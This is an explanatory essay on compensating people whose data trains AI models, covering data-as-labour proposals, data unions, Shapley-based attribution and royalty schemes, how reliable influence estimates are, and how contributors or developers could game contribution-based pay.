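In *Should We Treat Data as Labor?* (2018), Arrieta-Ibarra, Goff and colleagues, including the computer scientist Jaron Lanier and the economist Glen Weyl, argued that people should be paid for the data they produce. In their account, technology companies treat data as capital, a by-product of people's online activity that belongs to whoever collects it. If data counted as labour, it would belong to the people who produce it, and they would have a reason to produce better data. The legal scholar Eric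 Posner and Weyl developed the idea in their book *Radical Markets* (2018).

Critics usually object that the payments would be tiny. OpenAI and Anthropic together took in $27 billion in the third quarter of 2026. At that pace, sharing a tenth of their revenue among a billion people would give each person about $11 a year. Posner and Weyl reply that data does not always lose its value as quickly as critics assume. Once a system has learned an easy task, developers can move on to a harder one, and extra data becomes valuable again.

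Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues also proposed data unions, which would bargain for many contributors at once. In the example of the million contributors, each person could threaten to reduce revenue by 10 cents by withholding their data, while a union of all of them could threaten to reduce it by $99.9 million. The two archives also gained by merging when each could replace the other.

The removal experiments suggest that such a union would have to be very large. The sites that blocked AI crawlers held 8 per cent of the text in the experiment by Fan and colleagues, and removing that text made little difference. In Norway, some rights-holders saw the results from models trained on their newspapers and objected to the models' release. The researchers left out about a billion words and trained new models, which performed as well as the old ones. A union of medical publishers would probably have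 more leverage than a union of newspapers.

A strike by writers would also have limited effect if labs could keep using the text they had already copied. Annotators and specialists are in a stronger position, because labs need their future work. According to Oderinwale and Kazlauskas, data unions are still at an early stage. The clearest success they describe came from an ordinary trade union, which helped journalists at the French newspaper Le Monde win a 25 per cent share of the paper's AI licensing revenue.

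### Will developers need contributors less?

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, argues that better algorithms have driven most of the recent growth in what models can do, though he still regards compute as perhaps the most important resource for AI research (*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, 2026). *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates from Meta's Llama models that the compute needed for a given result falls by a factor of four to eight each year. If algorithms deserve most of the credit, the developers' claim to the gains looks stronger.

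However, algorithmic progress can include better data. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls one model more efficient than another if it reaches the same performance with less compute. By that definition, replacing junk web pages with good textbooks would count as a gain in efficiency. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 72 per cent of the gains it measured, on a logarithmic scale, to the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Most of the rest came from a better balance between model size and the amount of training text, which led developers to use more text for a model of a given size.

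Reinforcement learning may do more to change whose work developers need. A model first learns from large amounts of text in pretraining, then attempts tasks and receives feedback on the results in reinforcement learning. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, progress on a broad index of capabilities nearly doubled in pace around April 2024, roughly when leading labs began to rely more on reinforcement learning.

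A computer can check whether code runs, but not whether a financial analysis or an advertisement is good. AI companies have therefore spent billions of dollars on professionals who write detailed standards for good work, 凤凰网 reports. Mercor says about 30,000 professionals work on its platform each week. As reinforcement learning grows, more of the human contribution comes from specialists like these, and pretraining text may matter less. In the Norwegian study, a final round of training on nearly 5,000 written instructions and answers narrowed the gap between the models with and without copyrighted text.

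Synthetic data could further weaken contributors' bargaining position, even though the models that generate it learned from human writing. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas expect it to replace only part of the real data, because it covers unusual cases and new fields poorly. Kandpal and colleagues kept synthetic text out of the Common Pile because it was unclear whether a developer could put an open licence on the output of a model trained on unlicensed work.

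### What a defensible range would need

The contributors' share depends on how much a lab could earn without them. If the lab bargains with all its contributors as a single group, the Shapley value gives the group half of what the lab would lose if they left. For example, if the lab and its contributors can earn 100 together, the group gets half the difference between 100 and what the lab could earn alone.

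| The lab's best option without the contributors | Lab earns | Contributors' share |
|---|---|---|
| None, because there is no other text | 0 | 50 |
| Train on public-domain text | 20 | 40 |
| Hire people to write equivalent text for 30 | 70 | 15 |
| Use other websites that are almost as good | 98 | 1 |

The three kinds of evidence disagree partly because they assume different alternatives. Replacement cost assumes that the lab would hire writers. But if hiring them cost more than 80, the lab would do better with public-domain text, so the contributors' share could not rise above 40. In the opt-out experiment, the models had plenty of other websites to learn from, as in the last row of the table. Wages do not fit into the table because they come from a market where contributors compete with one another for work.

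Under this formula, the news publishers in the opt-out experiment might deserve almost nothing, while everyone whose writing went into the models might together deserve half, or more if rival labs competed for their data. To narrow that range, researchers would have to specify which contributors they mean and what text the developer could lawfully use instead, and measure lost revenue using models as large as the ones companies sell. The result would also depend on whether one lab lost the data or all of them did. If only one lab lost its medical texts, its hospital customers might switch to a rival, but if every lab lost such texts, many hospitals might keep buying the slightly worse product.

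## Can each contributor's share be computed?

To divide a developer's royalty pool according to what each data contributor added, someone has to estimate how much each piece of training data influenced a model or one of its outputs. Researchers call this problem data attribution. The most direct method is to retrain the model without some of the data and see what changes. Other methods need less computation because they collect information while the model trains or examine the finished model, but they do not measure quite the same thing.

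### Training the model again

In 2019 Ghorbani and Zou, and Jia and colleagues, proposed applying the Shapley value to training data, a method now known as Data Shapley. It needs a utility function, which gives a score to every set of data that someone might train on. Wang, Mittal and colleagues (2024), in *Data Shapley in One Training Run*, write it as

U(S) = Perf(A(S)),

where A is the procedure that trains a model on the data S, and Perf measures how well that model does on examples kept out of training.

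In the example of the lab and the two archives, the score could be the lab's earnings. If only the archives count as players, the lab has to train four models: one on public-domain data alone (earning 20), one that adds A (80), one that adds B (80) and one that adds both (100). Each archive adds 60 if it comes first and 20 if it comes second, so each has a Data Shapley value of 40, the average of the two.

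A group of n owners can form 2ⁿ sets, each needing its own model, so ten owners would need 1,024 models and 20 would need about a million. Jia and Pei (2026) note in *Shapley Value on Uncertain Data* that calculating the Shapley value exactly is "#P-hard", which means no known method avoids this exponential growth in every case.

The usual shortcut is to sample. The developer picks a random order of owners, adds their data one at a time, trains a new model after each addition and records how much the score rises. It then repeats this with other orders and averages each owner's results. In an example from Jia and Pei with three owners, the order 1, 2, 3 produces scores of 2, 5 and 9, so the owners add 2, 3 and 4. The order 2, 3, 1 produces scores of 1, 6 and 9, so owner 2 adds 1, owner 3 adds 5 and owner 1 adds 3. The averages are 2.5 for owner 1, 2 for owner 2 and 4.5 for owner 3. *Fast-DataShapley*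 (Sun, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to train fewer models. Once more data would barely raise the score, the developer can stop training and count the remaining contributions in that order as zero.

*Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (Xu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) uses 64 random orders of the data owners. That would take at most 640 training runs for 10 owners and 6,400 for 100, but with a million contributors a single order could take a million runs. Xu and colleagues reduce the computation by training a simple text classifier instead of a language model. They acknowledge that the sources might rank differently for a large model.

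### Keeping score during training

In-Run Data Shapley, which Wang and colleagues introduced, needs only the training run that produces the model. A model learns in many small updates, each based on a batch of training examples. Every example has a gradient, the direction in which a small change to the model's parameters would raise the error on that example fastest. The training program adds up the gradients in the batch and moves the parameters a short step in the direction opposite to the sum.

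The method treats each update as a separate game. The players are the examples in the batch, and the score is how much the update reduces the model's error on a chosen test text. Because Shapley values are additive, an example's value for the whole run is the sum of its values across the updates.

A short step changes the error almost in proportion to its length, which leads to a simple formula. If a fall in error counts as positive, the value of a training example z is approximately

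φ(z) ≈ Σ ηₜ gₜ(test) · gₜ(z).

The sum runs over the updates that used z, ηₜ is the step size at update t, and the two g terms are the gradients for the test text and the training example. The dot means multiplying the gradients parameter by parameter and adding the results. The total is positive when learning from z also makes the model better at the test text.

In a model with only two parameters, a step size of 0.01 and a test gradient of (2, 1), a document with the gradient (3, 0) gets 0.01 × (6 + 0) = 0.06. A document with the gradient (−1, 1) gets 0.01 × (−2 + 1) = −0.01, because learning from it made the model slightly worse at the test text. In this approximation, neither document's value depends on the other, so there is no need to average over orders. A more precise, second-order version accounts for dependence between documents, so near-copies of a text share the credit for it.

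Wang and colleagues tested both versions on GPT-2, a small language model. The error was generally under 10 per cent for the first-order formula and under 4 per cent for the second-order one. These figures measure how well each formula predicts the effect of a single update, so the final values may still differ from those obtained by retraining. Each update starts from parameters shaped by all the earlier data, so the method cannot be used to determine what the model would have been without a particular contributor. It can divide the improvement in one training run, but it cannot supply the coalition values, v(S), on which a bargain over revenue depends.

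However, the first-order version of the method takes hardly any longer than ordinary training, and the second-order version takes about twice as long. The method also finds bad data. In a sample of the Pile, a large collection of text that its makers had already curated, about 16 per cent of the pieces had negative second-order values. When Wang and colleagues removed those pieces and trained the model again, it needed about 25 per cent fewer updates to reach the same error.

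Some of the 16 per cent was junk, but some may just have been unlike the test texts. When the test was a piece of mathematics, scientific papers had by far the highest value. General web pages had positive values at first, but these soon turned negative and ended close to zero. A royalty scheme based on that test would pay the people who wrote those pages almost nothing, even though the model may have learned basic grammar from them.

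The method can detect a text's contribution even without verbatim copying. Wang and colleagues had GPT-4 write new versions of training texts, then checked where the method ranked each original among about 320,000 pieces. The original's average rank was 32 for heavy paraphrases and about 142 for new texts on a similar topic. For the latter, a standard word-matching search ranked the original near 21,000th. A high rank does not determine how much money the original's owner should receive.

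### Working back from the finished model

Influence functions estimate how a model's output would change if one training example had counted for slightly less. They also compare gradients, but use only the finished model:

influence = g(output)ᵀ H⁻¹ g(z).

The Hessian, H, describes how the training error curves as the parameters change. Dividing by it in effect gives less weight to features that most of the training data share.

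A model with billions of parameters has gradients with billions of entries, so storing one for every document is impractical. A method called TRAK shrinks each gradient with a random projection, which mixes its entries into a much shorter list of numbers while roughly preserving how similar any two gradients are. LoGra compresses the input and output sides of each layer separately, so the projection itself needs less memory. A developer can compute the compressed gradients once and then compare them with any number of outputs.

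*LoRIF* (Li, Le and colleagues, 2026) compresses the gradients further. For the 70-billion-parameter version of Apertus, LoGra needed about 1.9 terabytes to cover 3.8 million training examples, or half a megabyte each. LoRIF scored better in the paper's test with about 360 gigabytes. At LoGra's rate, a billion documents would take up half a petabyte, which a large developer could afford. Computing the gradients may be a bigger obstacle, because it requires another pass through the training data.

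Influence functions approximate what the developer would lose if one example were missing, which differs from a Shapley value. If the two archives held identical data, the lab would lose nothing if either one were missing, so each would score zero, even though together they would add 60.

### From scores to royalties

The Shapley Royalty Share is the scheme in which Wang and colleagues propose dividing royalties among copyright owners. Its utility function measures how much more likely a set of owners makes a particular output. For an output x produced in response to a prompt Q,

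v(S) = log [ p_S(x | Q) / p_∅(x | Q) ],

where p_S is the probability of producing x for a model that learned from the owners in S, and p_∅ is the probability for a model that learned only from public-domain data. Owner i then receives the fraction

φᵢ / Σⱼ φⱼ

of the royalty, after the scheme replaces any negative Shapley value with zero.

Suppose A's data alone makes a passage 1,024 times as likely, B's data alone makes it 4 times as likely, and both together make it 2,048 times as likely. The utilities are the base-2 logarithms of these numbers, which are 10, 2 and 11. A adds 10 if it comes first and 9 if it comes second, so its value is the average, 9.5. B's value is 1.5. A gets 86 per cent of the royalty and B 14 per cent. If the user paid $1 and the developer put 10 cents of it into the pool, A would receive 8.6 cents and B 1.4 cents.

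Bargaining, law or some other rule still has to set the 10 cents. In a supplement, Wang and colleagues suggest adding the developer as a player without whom nobody can produce anything. This would give the developer about 52 per cent in the example, and in their tests the developer's share was much larger than any owner's. But the calculation measures only what makes an output likely. It leaves out the cost of training and the price of the product, so it is a weak basis for setting the developer's cut.

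In the main experiment, the researchers gave an image generator, Stable Diffusion, extra training on paintings by different combinations of Van Gogh, Monet, Picasso and Rembrandt, then calculated each painter's share for the pictures it produced. The painter whose style a picture imitated received the largest share, and the scheme also identified the painters when a picture mixed their styles. In a test with a small language model, five imaginary owners each held one type of text. For a medical abstract, the collection of medical abstracts had the highest value and full medical papers also scored well, while proceedings of the European Parliament had a negative value. For a speech in Swedish, the parliamentary proceedings had nearly all the value.

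These results are plausible, but they mainly show that the credit goes where one would expect, and they cannot show that 60 per cent is a more accurate share than 50. Stable Diffusion was also not a true public-domain baseline, because it had trained on a huge collection of web images that probably included these painters' work.

The formula divides each owner's value by the total, so it pays out the whole pool however little the owners added. In a test with logos, the owners were Sprite, Starbucks, Vodafone and Google, but the prompts asked for Coca-Cola and DHL logos. The shares came out nearly equal. Wang and colleagues regard this as the right result because no owner gets a disproportionate amount, but it also means that Starbucks would be paid for a DHL logo. One remedy would be a pool that shrinks when the owners' combined contribution is small. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that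 their utility stands in for revenue that nobody can observe, and that Shapley's efficiency axiom loses its meaning when only ratios matter.

### Contributors at different stages

Some of the work that goes into a commercial model builds on other work. Suppose a raw dataset and a synthetic dataset made from it are each worth 60 alone and 70 together. Data Shapley gives each 35, but half of its calculation assumes that the synthetic data came first, which is impossible. *Rethinking Data Value* (Zheng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) proposes Asymmetric Data Shapley, which considers only the orders that could have happened and so gives the raw data 60 and the synthetic data 10. In the paper's experiments, ignoring the order of production moved credit from useful raw data to redundant copies.

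The same rule can hurt those who contribute first. If raw data were worth nothing until a cleaning service made it usable, and the cleaned data were worth 70, the service would get all 70. Ordinary Shapley values would give the data supplier and the service 35 each. Authors of pretraining text could lose out in the same way if a model earns little until specialists have refined it. Following the order of production is therefore a decision about fairness as well as a correction.

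In *AME*, Shi, Pei and colleagues (2026) divide credit for an image among the training pictures, the base model, the people who refined it and the prompt. They calculate Shapley values within each stage, then reduce those of earlier stages, multiplying a contribution by about 0.90 if it is one stage before the output and by about 0.84 if it is two. They chose these weights to match human judgments, and other judges might have produced different ones. They expect no more than about 10 participants in each stage.

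Other work tries to reduce the computation required. Sun and colleagues train a second model to predict the Shapley values for any new output, which avoids retraining the main model each time. They tested this on image classifiers. They also group similar data. With 100 contributors in 10 equal groups, calculating one person's value involves 19 players (10 individuals and the 9 other groups) instead of 100. *In-Run Data Shapley for Adam Optimizer* (2026) derives a version of the In-Run formula for Adam, a popular training procedure that the original formula did not cover.

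### How well do the estimates hold up?

The best way to check a method's estimates is to remove some data, retrain the model and compare the result with the method's prediction. This takes so much computation that researchers mostly do it on small models and use weaker checks for larger ones. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (Dai, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) used about 5,700 GPU-hours to check influence estimates by retraining, for models that learned from 100 million words or fewer.

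| Model | Data scored | Check |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small (124 million parameters) | 1,024 examples | Remove single examples and retrain |
| Qwen3.5-4B (4 billion) | Documents about invented facts | Compare with the known sources |
| Pythia-6.9B (6.9 billion) | Fine-tuning data | Remove the top-ranked examples and retrain |
| Apertus-70B (70 billion) | 3.8 million fine-tuning examples | Train for one more step on the top-ranked examples |
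| Qwen (110 billion) | 512 passages of text | Speed only |

In the 110-billion-parameter test, *dattri-LLM* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) showed that the calculation can run on four GPUs, but not that its results are accurate. The largest model with any check of accuracy is Apertus-70B, which Li and colleagues used. They trained it for one more step on the examples that LoRIF ranked highest for an answer, and the answer became about 0.4 per cent more likely in their best setting. This shows that the examples were relevant, but not what the model would have been like without them. The data also came from fine-tuning, a later and much smaller stage of training, and Li and colleagues leave tests on full pretraining data to future work.

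The largest test in the table with actual retraining used Pythia-6.9B. *Toward Efficient Influence Function* (2025) describes removing the most influential fine-tuning data and training again, and notes that removing a small part of a large dataset makes only a marginal difference. For GPT-2 small, Li and colleagues removed 50 examples one at a time and repeated the training from 50 random starting points. LoRIF's ranking had a correlation of about 0.40 with the true effects, compared with 0.36 for LoGra (1 would be a perfect match and 0 no better than chance). Correlations at this level may be enough to find examples worth inspecting, but they are a poor basis for paying individuals.

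Repetition causes some of the worst errors. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, taught a 4-billion-parameter model invented facts, so that only the documents they supplied could explain its answers. With one document per fact, the attribution method TRAK identified the right one about 90 per cent of the time. With 50 differently worded documents per fact, it found fewer than 10 per cent of them. Adding irrelevant documents that imitated the wording of the questions reduced its success to almost zero. A story that 50 newspapers report is a similar case, and all 50 would have a claim to be paid.

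Yu and colleagues traced the problem to averaging over whole documents, which obscures the few words that contain the evidence for a fact. The usual measure of error also gives almost no weight to words the model already predicts with confidence, and these may be the words that state the fact. Correcting both faults raised the proportion of correct documents found, by 35 to 72 percentage points across several methods. The poor results may therefore reflect fixable mistakes more than a basic limit, although facts in real training data are much messier than invented ones.

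Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, tested influence functions on real text. They trained small models with and without the sentences that linked two things, such as Warsaw and Poland, and studied the facts that a model learned only when it had those sentences. Of the ten sentences that influence functions ranked highest, at most 35 per cent in one collection and 26 per cent in Wikipedia mentioned both halves of the fact. Many of the others mentioned only one half, which may still have helped the model to learn. But 22 per cent of the top-ranked Wikipedia sentences were fragments without a full verb, such as a place and a date, apparently because the method gives short texts too much weight. Sindlinger and colleagues warn that such errors could lead to unfair compensation. They also cite a test on models with 7 and 35 billion parameters in which documents supporting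 a fact ranked in the top 500 in only 30 to 55 per cent of cases.

Earlier work reached similar conclusions. *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) reports that influence functions perform poorly across a range of tasks, and *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites recent findings that their estimates can correspond only weakly to the effects of changing the data.

### Which shares could a royalty scheme calculate?

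A scheme with a few large owners is feasible. With five owners, the developer would have to train 32 models. If it used smaller stand-in models that cost $1 million each, this would take about 3 per cent of a $1 billion pool. Ten owners would require 1,024 models, which would cost more than the whole pool, so the developer would have to estimate the shares from a sample of them. Wang and colleagues expect the Shapley Royalty Share to work best with a handful of owners, each with enough data to make a clear difference to the model. To save money, they suggest calculating shares for a small sample of outputs and applying the average to the day's revenue. The main risk is that the owners' shares might rank differently for the commercial model than for the stand-in.

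Shares for millions of individual authors are much harder to compute. In the earlier example with a million contributors, one person's withdrawal reduced earnings of $99.9 million by about 10 cents. But training is partly random, for example in the order of the documents, so two models trained on the same data will differ slightly. Suppose chance alone moved earnings by 0.1 per cent, or about $100,000. The developer would then have to average roughly a trillion pairs of training runs to detect the 10-cent difference.

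In-Run Data Shapley and influence functions avoid this by scoring every document without more training runs. But an In-Run score describes only one run, and a second run with the documents in a different order could change an author's payment. For someone with thousands of documents, some of that luck would average out, but a bias in favour of short fragments, or against facts that many people have reported, would remain. A more defensible approach would be to calculate shares for large groups, such as medical journals or cooking sites, and divide each group's money among its members in proportion to a simple measure such as word count. Under a word-count rule, however, an excellent cooking site would earn no more per word than a bad one.

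Shares are easiest to compute for pages that an AI system looks up while answering. If the system reads five pages before it replies, the developer can use the log-likelihood formula from the Shapley Royalty Share to calculate how likely the same answer would have been with each of the 32 possible sets of pages. This requires no training, and the developer could do it for one answer in a thousand. The system also records which pages it used. But a page gets little credit if the model already knew the answer from training, even if it learned it from an older copy of that page. And when ten sites carry the same story, only the ones the search engine returns can earn anything.

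### Choosing the test and checking the sums

Every method needs someone to decide what counts as success for the model. A scheme that tests the model on mathematics will favour scientific papers, while one that tests it on conversation might favour forums. The Shapley Royalty Share uses the outputs that customers request, which tracks revenue more closely. But under a flat monthly subscription, no output has its own price, so a joke and a legal opinion would count equally unless the developer found a way to weight them.

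The calculation also identifies a document, not the person who should be paid for it. The highest-ranked copy of an article may be on a site that republished it without permission. Asymmetric Data Shapley works only if someone has recorded which datasets came from which, and for old web text those records often do not exist.

Finally, the developer holds almost everything these methods need. In-Run Data Shapley requires gradients from every update and a test set chosen before training starts, although a developer that saved intermediate versions of the model could approximate the values later. Influence functions require the finished model's parameters and the training documents. A contributor told that their share was 0.002 per cent could not check it. Xu and colleagues propose publishing a cryptographic fingerprint of the data and of each step in the calculation, so that nobody could alter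 the records later without detection. They point out that this would not prove that the developer had done the calculation correctly. An independent auditor could check that only with access to the developer's data and saved models, and enough computing power to repeat part of the work.

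## Can contribution-based pay be gamed?

Researchers usually test attribution methods on data whose owners have nothing to gain from the result. If pay depended on attribution scores, contributors would have a reason to submit whatever scored well, and developers would have a reason to train models in ways that reduced what they owed. A payment rule is incentive-compatible if no party gains by gaming it. Paying contributors by Shapley value is not incentive-compatible, even if the values are exact.

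### Registering the same data twice

Suppose archives A and B share a royalty pool of 80. As before, each adds 60 if it comes first and 20 if it comes second, so the Shapley value gives each of them 40. A then registers a copy of its archive under another name. The copy does not improve the model, but at least one of A's two names now comes before B in two orders out of three, instead of one out of two. A's two names together receive ⅔ × 60 + ⅓ × 20 = 46.7, and B's payment falls to 33.3.

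Han and colleagues call this replication. They proved that, under the Shapley value, replication never lowers the copier's total if data has diminishing returns and a copy adds nothing to the original. Each extra copy adds less than the last, and the total approaches what the copier's data would earn alone. With ten names, A would receive 56.4 of the 80, and with enough names it could get almost 60.

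The Banzhaf value, which gives equal weight to every possible group of the other contributors, is less exposed. Each of A's two names adds value only to groups without the other, which are half of all groups, so each name earns half of what A earned before and A's side still gets 40. With three names, each would earn a quarter of A's original payment, and A would get 30 in total. But A's first copy also lowers B's value to 30, so the payments add up to only 70. If the scheme scales them up to pay out the whole pool, A's side gets 45.7 and copying is profitable again.

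Han and colleagues also designed a "Robust Shapley value", which gives less weight to small groups of contributors, where copied data earns the most. Leave-one-out, a simpler rule, pays each name according to how much worse the model would be without its data. Under both rules, copying lowers a contributor's pay, but more of the pool is left unpaid.

| Rule | A before copying | A's side after one copy | B after | Total paid after |
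|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley | 40 | 46.7 | 33.3 | 80 |
| Banzhaf | 40 | 40 | 30 | 70 |
| Banzhaf, scaled up to 80 | 40 | 45.7 | 34.3 | 80 |
| Robust Shapley | 40 | 26.7 | 23.3 | 50 |
| Leave-one-out | 20 | 0 | 20 | 20 |

Under the Shapley value, copying can also reduce the copier's share. If the lab is itself a player, as in the original example of the lab and the two archives, one copy lowers A's share from 16.7 to 13.3. B's share also falls to 13.3, and the lab's rises from 66.7 to 73.3. A loses because it earns something only when the lab arrives before both of its names, which happens in one order out of three instead of one out of two. The archives are worthless without the lab, so the assumption of diminishing returns no longer holds, and the copy gives the lab one more substitute. Whether copying pays therefore depends on whom the scheme counts as a player. The risk is in schemes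 that leave out the developer and divide a pool among data owners, as the Shapley Royalty Share does.

A stranger could also copy A's data. Under the Shapley value, A and the stranger would then receive 23.3 each, so A would lose 16.7 despite having done nothing wrong. Leave-one-out would pay A nothing. In an experiment by Zheng and colleagues, the payment for a raw dataset fell to half its original amount when one duplicate joined and to a third when a second joined. If records show which dataset came first, their order-aware rule avoids this by paying the duplicates nothing.

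Contributors can gain without copying anything if they take data that is useful only as a whole and split it between several names. *Quotient Semivalues for False-Name-Resistant Data Attribution* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) gives an example with two providers whose datasets are worthless apart. If the pool is 80, each provider gets 40. If one provider splits its dataset between two names, and the model needs both halves, each of the three names gets 26.7, so that provider collects 53.3. Burnat and Davidson proved that no rule can pay every registered name its exact Shapley value and also make false names unprofitable in every case. Here too, the Banzhaf value removes the gain from a second name, but scaling it up to pay out the whole pool restores the gain.

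### Making data look more influential

A contributor can also change the data itself. *Adversarial Attacks on Data Attribution* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2024, a different team from the one that proposed the Shapley Royalty Share) studied a scheme in which people contribute data in repeated rounds. For each test example, the developer pays a fixed amount for the 100 training examples with the highest influence scores. One attack needs only query access to the current model. The contributor makes small changes to an example until the model becomes less sure of the right answer, because unusual examples tend to have high influence scores.

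The researchers tried this on a small language model trained on Shakespeare. The attacker supplied 20 of the 6,274 training passages. Altering their wording raised the attacker's share of the pay from 0.35 to 0.92 per cent, or 263 per cent of the honest level. In tests with images, this attack and another that relied on imitation models raised pay to between 185 and 644 per cent of the honest level. Random changes of the same size had little effect. A developer could reject passages that are unusually difficult for its model, but honest writing on a rare subject may be just as difficult.

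Later work found a similar weakness in federated learning, which lets hospitals and other organisations train a shared model without pooling their records. Each participant trains the model on its own data and sends back only the changes to its parameters. In *On the Fragility of Data Attribution When Learning Is Distributed*, Gao, Hui and colleagues (2026) gave one of ten participants a generator of synthetic images, which it used to produce examples of categories missing from its own data. It adjusted these images until its update resembled normal progress in direction and size. In one test its measured share rose from 5.5 to 16.8 per cent, which moved it from last place to second.

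The attacker may have deserved some of that credit, since the synthetic images filled real gaps. But its share rose in all nine combinations of model and dataset, while the shared model's accuracy fell in six of them, by up to 4.4 percentage points. Participants who already ranked near the top gained little. A standard filter for unusual updates caught the attacker in at most 2 per cent of rounds, while picking a participant at random would have caught it in 10 per cent. Gao and colleagues knew of no defence designed for this problem.

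### What a developer can do

Developers are in a stronger position, because they decide how to train the model that an auditor will examine. Yadav, Wu and Chaudhuri (2024), in *Influence-based Attributions can be Manipulated*, showed how to tamper with influence scores for simple classifiers. Keating, Torp and colleagues (2026), in *FU-AUTHOR*, asked whether a developer could lower its bill through ordinary training choices, without seeing the scores or knowing how the auditor calculates them.

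Researchers trained a language model with 11 million parameters on 20 popular books from Project Gutenberg, a library of out-of-copyright works. In each of five trials, the developer could use five books for free, and the other 15 belonged to authors it had to pay. An independent auditor had the original books and the model that users would see. At each of 1,000 points in the model's output, the auditor split the pay equally among the 1,000 training examples with the highest scores, and the developer kept the share assigned to its free books. Before any manipulation, the authors received 72 cents of each dollar, close to the 75 per cent of the books that they owned.

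The developer then trained the model further on the authors' books, which lowered the authors' pay. TRAK and LoGra both compare gradients, and Keating and colleagues argue that text a model has learned well has smaller gradients and so loses credit. The developer could lower the pay more by also making the model partly forget the free books (unlearning), which makes those books' gradients larger.

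| Further training | Next-token accuracy on authors' books | Outputs matched to the right book | Authors' share (TRAK) | Authors' share (LoGra) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | .681 | .674 | 72 cents | 72 cents |
| On authors' books | .605 | .824 | 65 cents | 67 cents |
| With mild unlearning | .580 | .792 | 47 cents | 61 cents |
| With stronger unlearning | .484 | .821 | 26 cents | 60 cents |

The strongest version cut the authors' pay by 62.5 per cent under TRAK and 16.7 per cent under LoGra. Under TRAK, the worst-hit author's share fell from 13 cents to 1 cent.

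Keating and colleagues conclude that the developer kept or increased the value it drew from the authors' books, because GPT-4o, acting as a judge, matched more of the outputs to the right book. But the model's accuracy at predicting the next character in unseen parts of those books fell from 68.1% to 48.4%. A company could hardly sell a model that had deteriorated so much. The judge only had to pick which of 20 books a passage sounded like, so a model that exaggerated an author's mannerisms might pass while writing nonsense.

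The 62.5 per cent cut is therefore weak evidence that a developer can keep the value of the data without paying for it. The version with mild unlearning is more worrying. It reduced accuracy by about 15 per cent, while the authors' pay fell by 36 per cent under TRAK but only 15 per cent under LoGra.

A developer would be tempted to game the payments if the savings exceeded the sales lost by making the model worse. If the pool were 10 per cent of revenue, the authors' 72 cents on the dollar would be 7.2 per cent of revenue. The strongest version would save the developer roughly 4.5 per cent of revenue and the mild one roughly 2.6 per cent. A visibly worse model could easily lose more than that in sales. But the damage might be smaller in larger models, and Keating and colleagues plan tests on models with 8 to 30 billion parameters. A developer could also choose the training method with the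 smallest royalty bill from several that work equally well. Outsiders would find it hard to prove the motive, since each step has an ordinary technical justification.

The saving also depends on a rule that lets the developer keep the money when its free books score well. If the developer had to pay the whole pool to outside owners, as under the Shapley Royalty Share, shifting credit to free books would save it nothing. The developer could still shift money between authors, for example away from one who was suing it. In an illustration with two scripts, Keating and colleagues cut the payment for a *Star Wars*-like passage from 45 cents to 10, and the credit moved to *Romeo and Juliet*.

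### Who would take part?

Contributors can also respond to a payment rule by choosing not to participate. Anagnostides and colleagues describe a case with only four contributors in which participation under Shapley payments never settles. They note that Parallel, a startup building a search engine for AI agents, already estimates Shapley values to pay publishers whose work the agents use.

The third contributor always wants to take part, but the other three drive one another out. In one version, the first contributor's costs equal 25 per cent of the budget. It receives 29.4 per cent when only it and the third take part, but 24.4 per cent once the second joins, so it leaves. The fourth then joins, so the second leaves. The first returns, so the fourth leaves. The second then returns, and the cycle repeats. Each move gains the contributor making it less than 1 per cent of the budget, so real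 contributors might not bother. The example proves that Shapley payments cannot guarantee stability, but not that instability would be common.

Anagnostides and colleagues propose a marginal-contribution rule, which pays people in proportion to what the platform would lose without them. Under this rule, people always stop joining and leaving the group eventually, although this can take a very long time. Contributors whose data has some value gain by joining or leaving only if the move raises a particular product: the value of the participants' data, multiplied by (1 − cost/budget) for each participant. Since the number of possible groups is finite, the product can't keep rising forever, so the moves must stop.

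The rule guarantees roughly half of what a fully informed buyer could get for the same money, but only 40 per cent if one contributor's costs are a third of the budget. Anagnostides and colleagues proved that no rule can guarantee more than half if it ignores costs and doesn't use randomness.

However, the rule leaves the overlap between contributors unpaid. With a pool of 80, A and B would receive 20 each, and the platform would keep the other 40. In the earlier example of a million contributors, a pool of $10 million would give each person about a cent. Some would leave, and payments to the rest would rise until they covered the costs of those who stayed. The rule is a sensible way to buy new data on a fixed budget, but it does much less for people whose work the developer already has. A developer that kept the unpaid money would also gain by collecting overlapping data.

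### Which defences help?

Deduplication is the obvious answer to copying. Burnat and Davidson group duplicate and near-duplicate documents and treat each group as a single player. In their simulations, submitting them under several names raised a cheat's Shapley pay to 1.74 times the honest level, and grouping lowered it to 0.96 times. Grouping A with its copy would restore the payments of 40 each.

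The scheme has to set how similar two documents must be to be grouped together. A strict standard misses paraphrases, while a loose one groups articles by honest reporters who covered the same event. No single standard is likely to suit every kind of data, since changing it had opposite effects on images and text in Burnat and Davidson's tests. The scheme also has to divide the money within each group. If it pays every name equally, a thief who registers nine copies of someone's article under different names takes 90 per cent of the group's money.

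Deduplication cannot detect a split dataset, because the halves do not resemble each other. The scheme needs verified identities to do that, which it could establish through identity checks, licence records or links between accounts. However, a verified identity does not prove that the person wrote the work. The scheme could also charge a fee for each name. In the example of the split dataset, a second name gains the splitter 13.3, a third 6.7 and a fourth 4. A fee of 5 would therefore stop the splitter at three names, and a fee of 14 would make splitting unprofitable. But a fee also shuts out anyone whose honest share is smaller than the fee, which would include most individual authors.

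Payment by group makes shares easier to calculate, but a large owner could still divide its catalogue among subsidiaries to increase its share. *Faithful Group Shapley Value* (2025) calls this a shell company attack. Dividing each group's money by word count is even easier to game. Suppose two cooking sites of equal length share 80, and one publishes every page twice. It would receive 53.3, more than the 46.7 that A got by copying under the Shapley value. Removing duplicates would prevent this, but would not stop a site from adding pages of machine-written filler.

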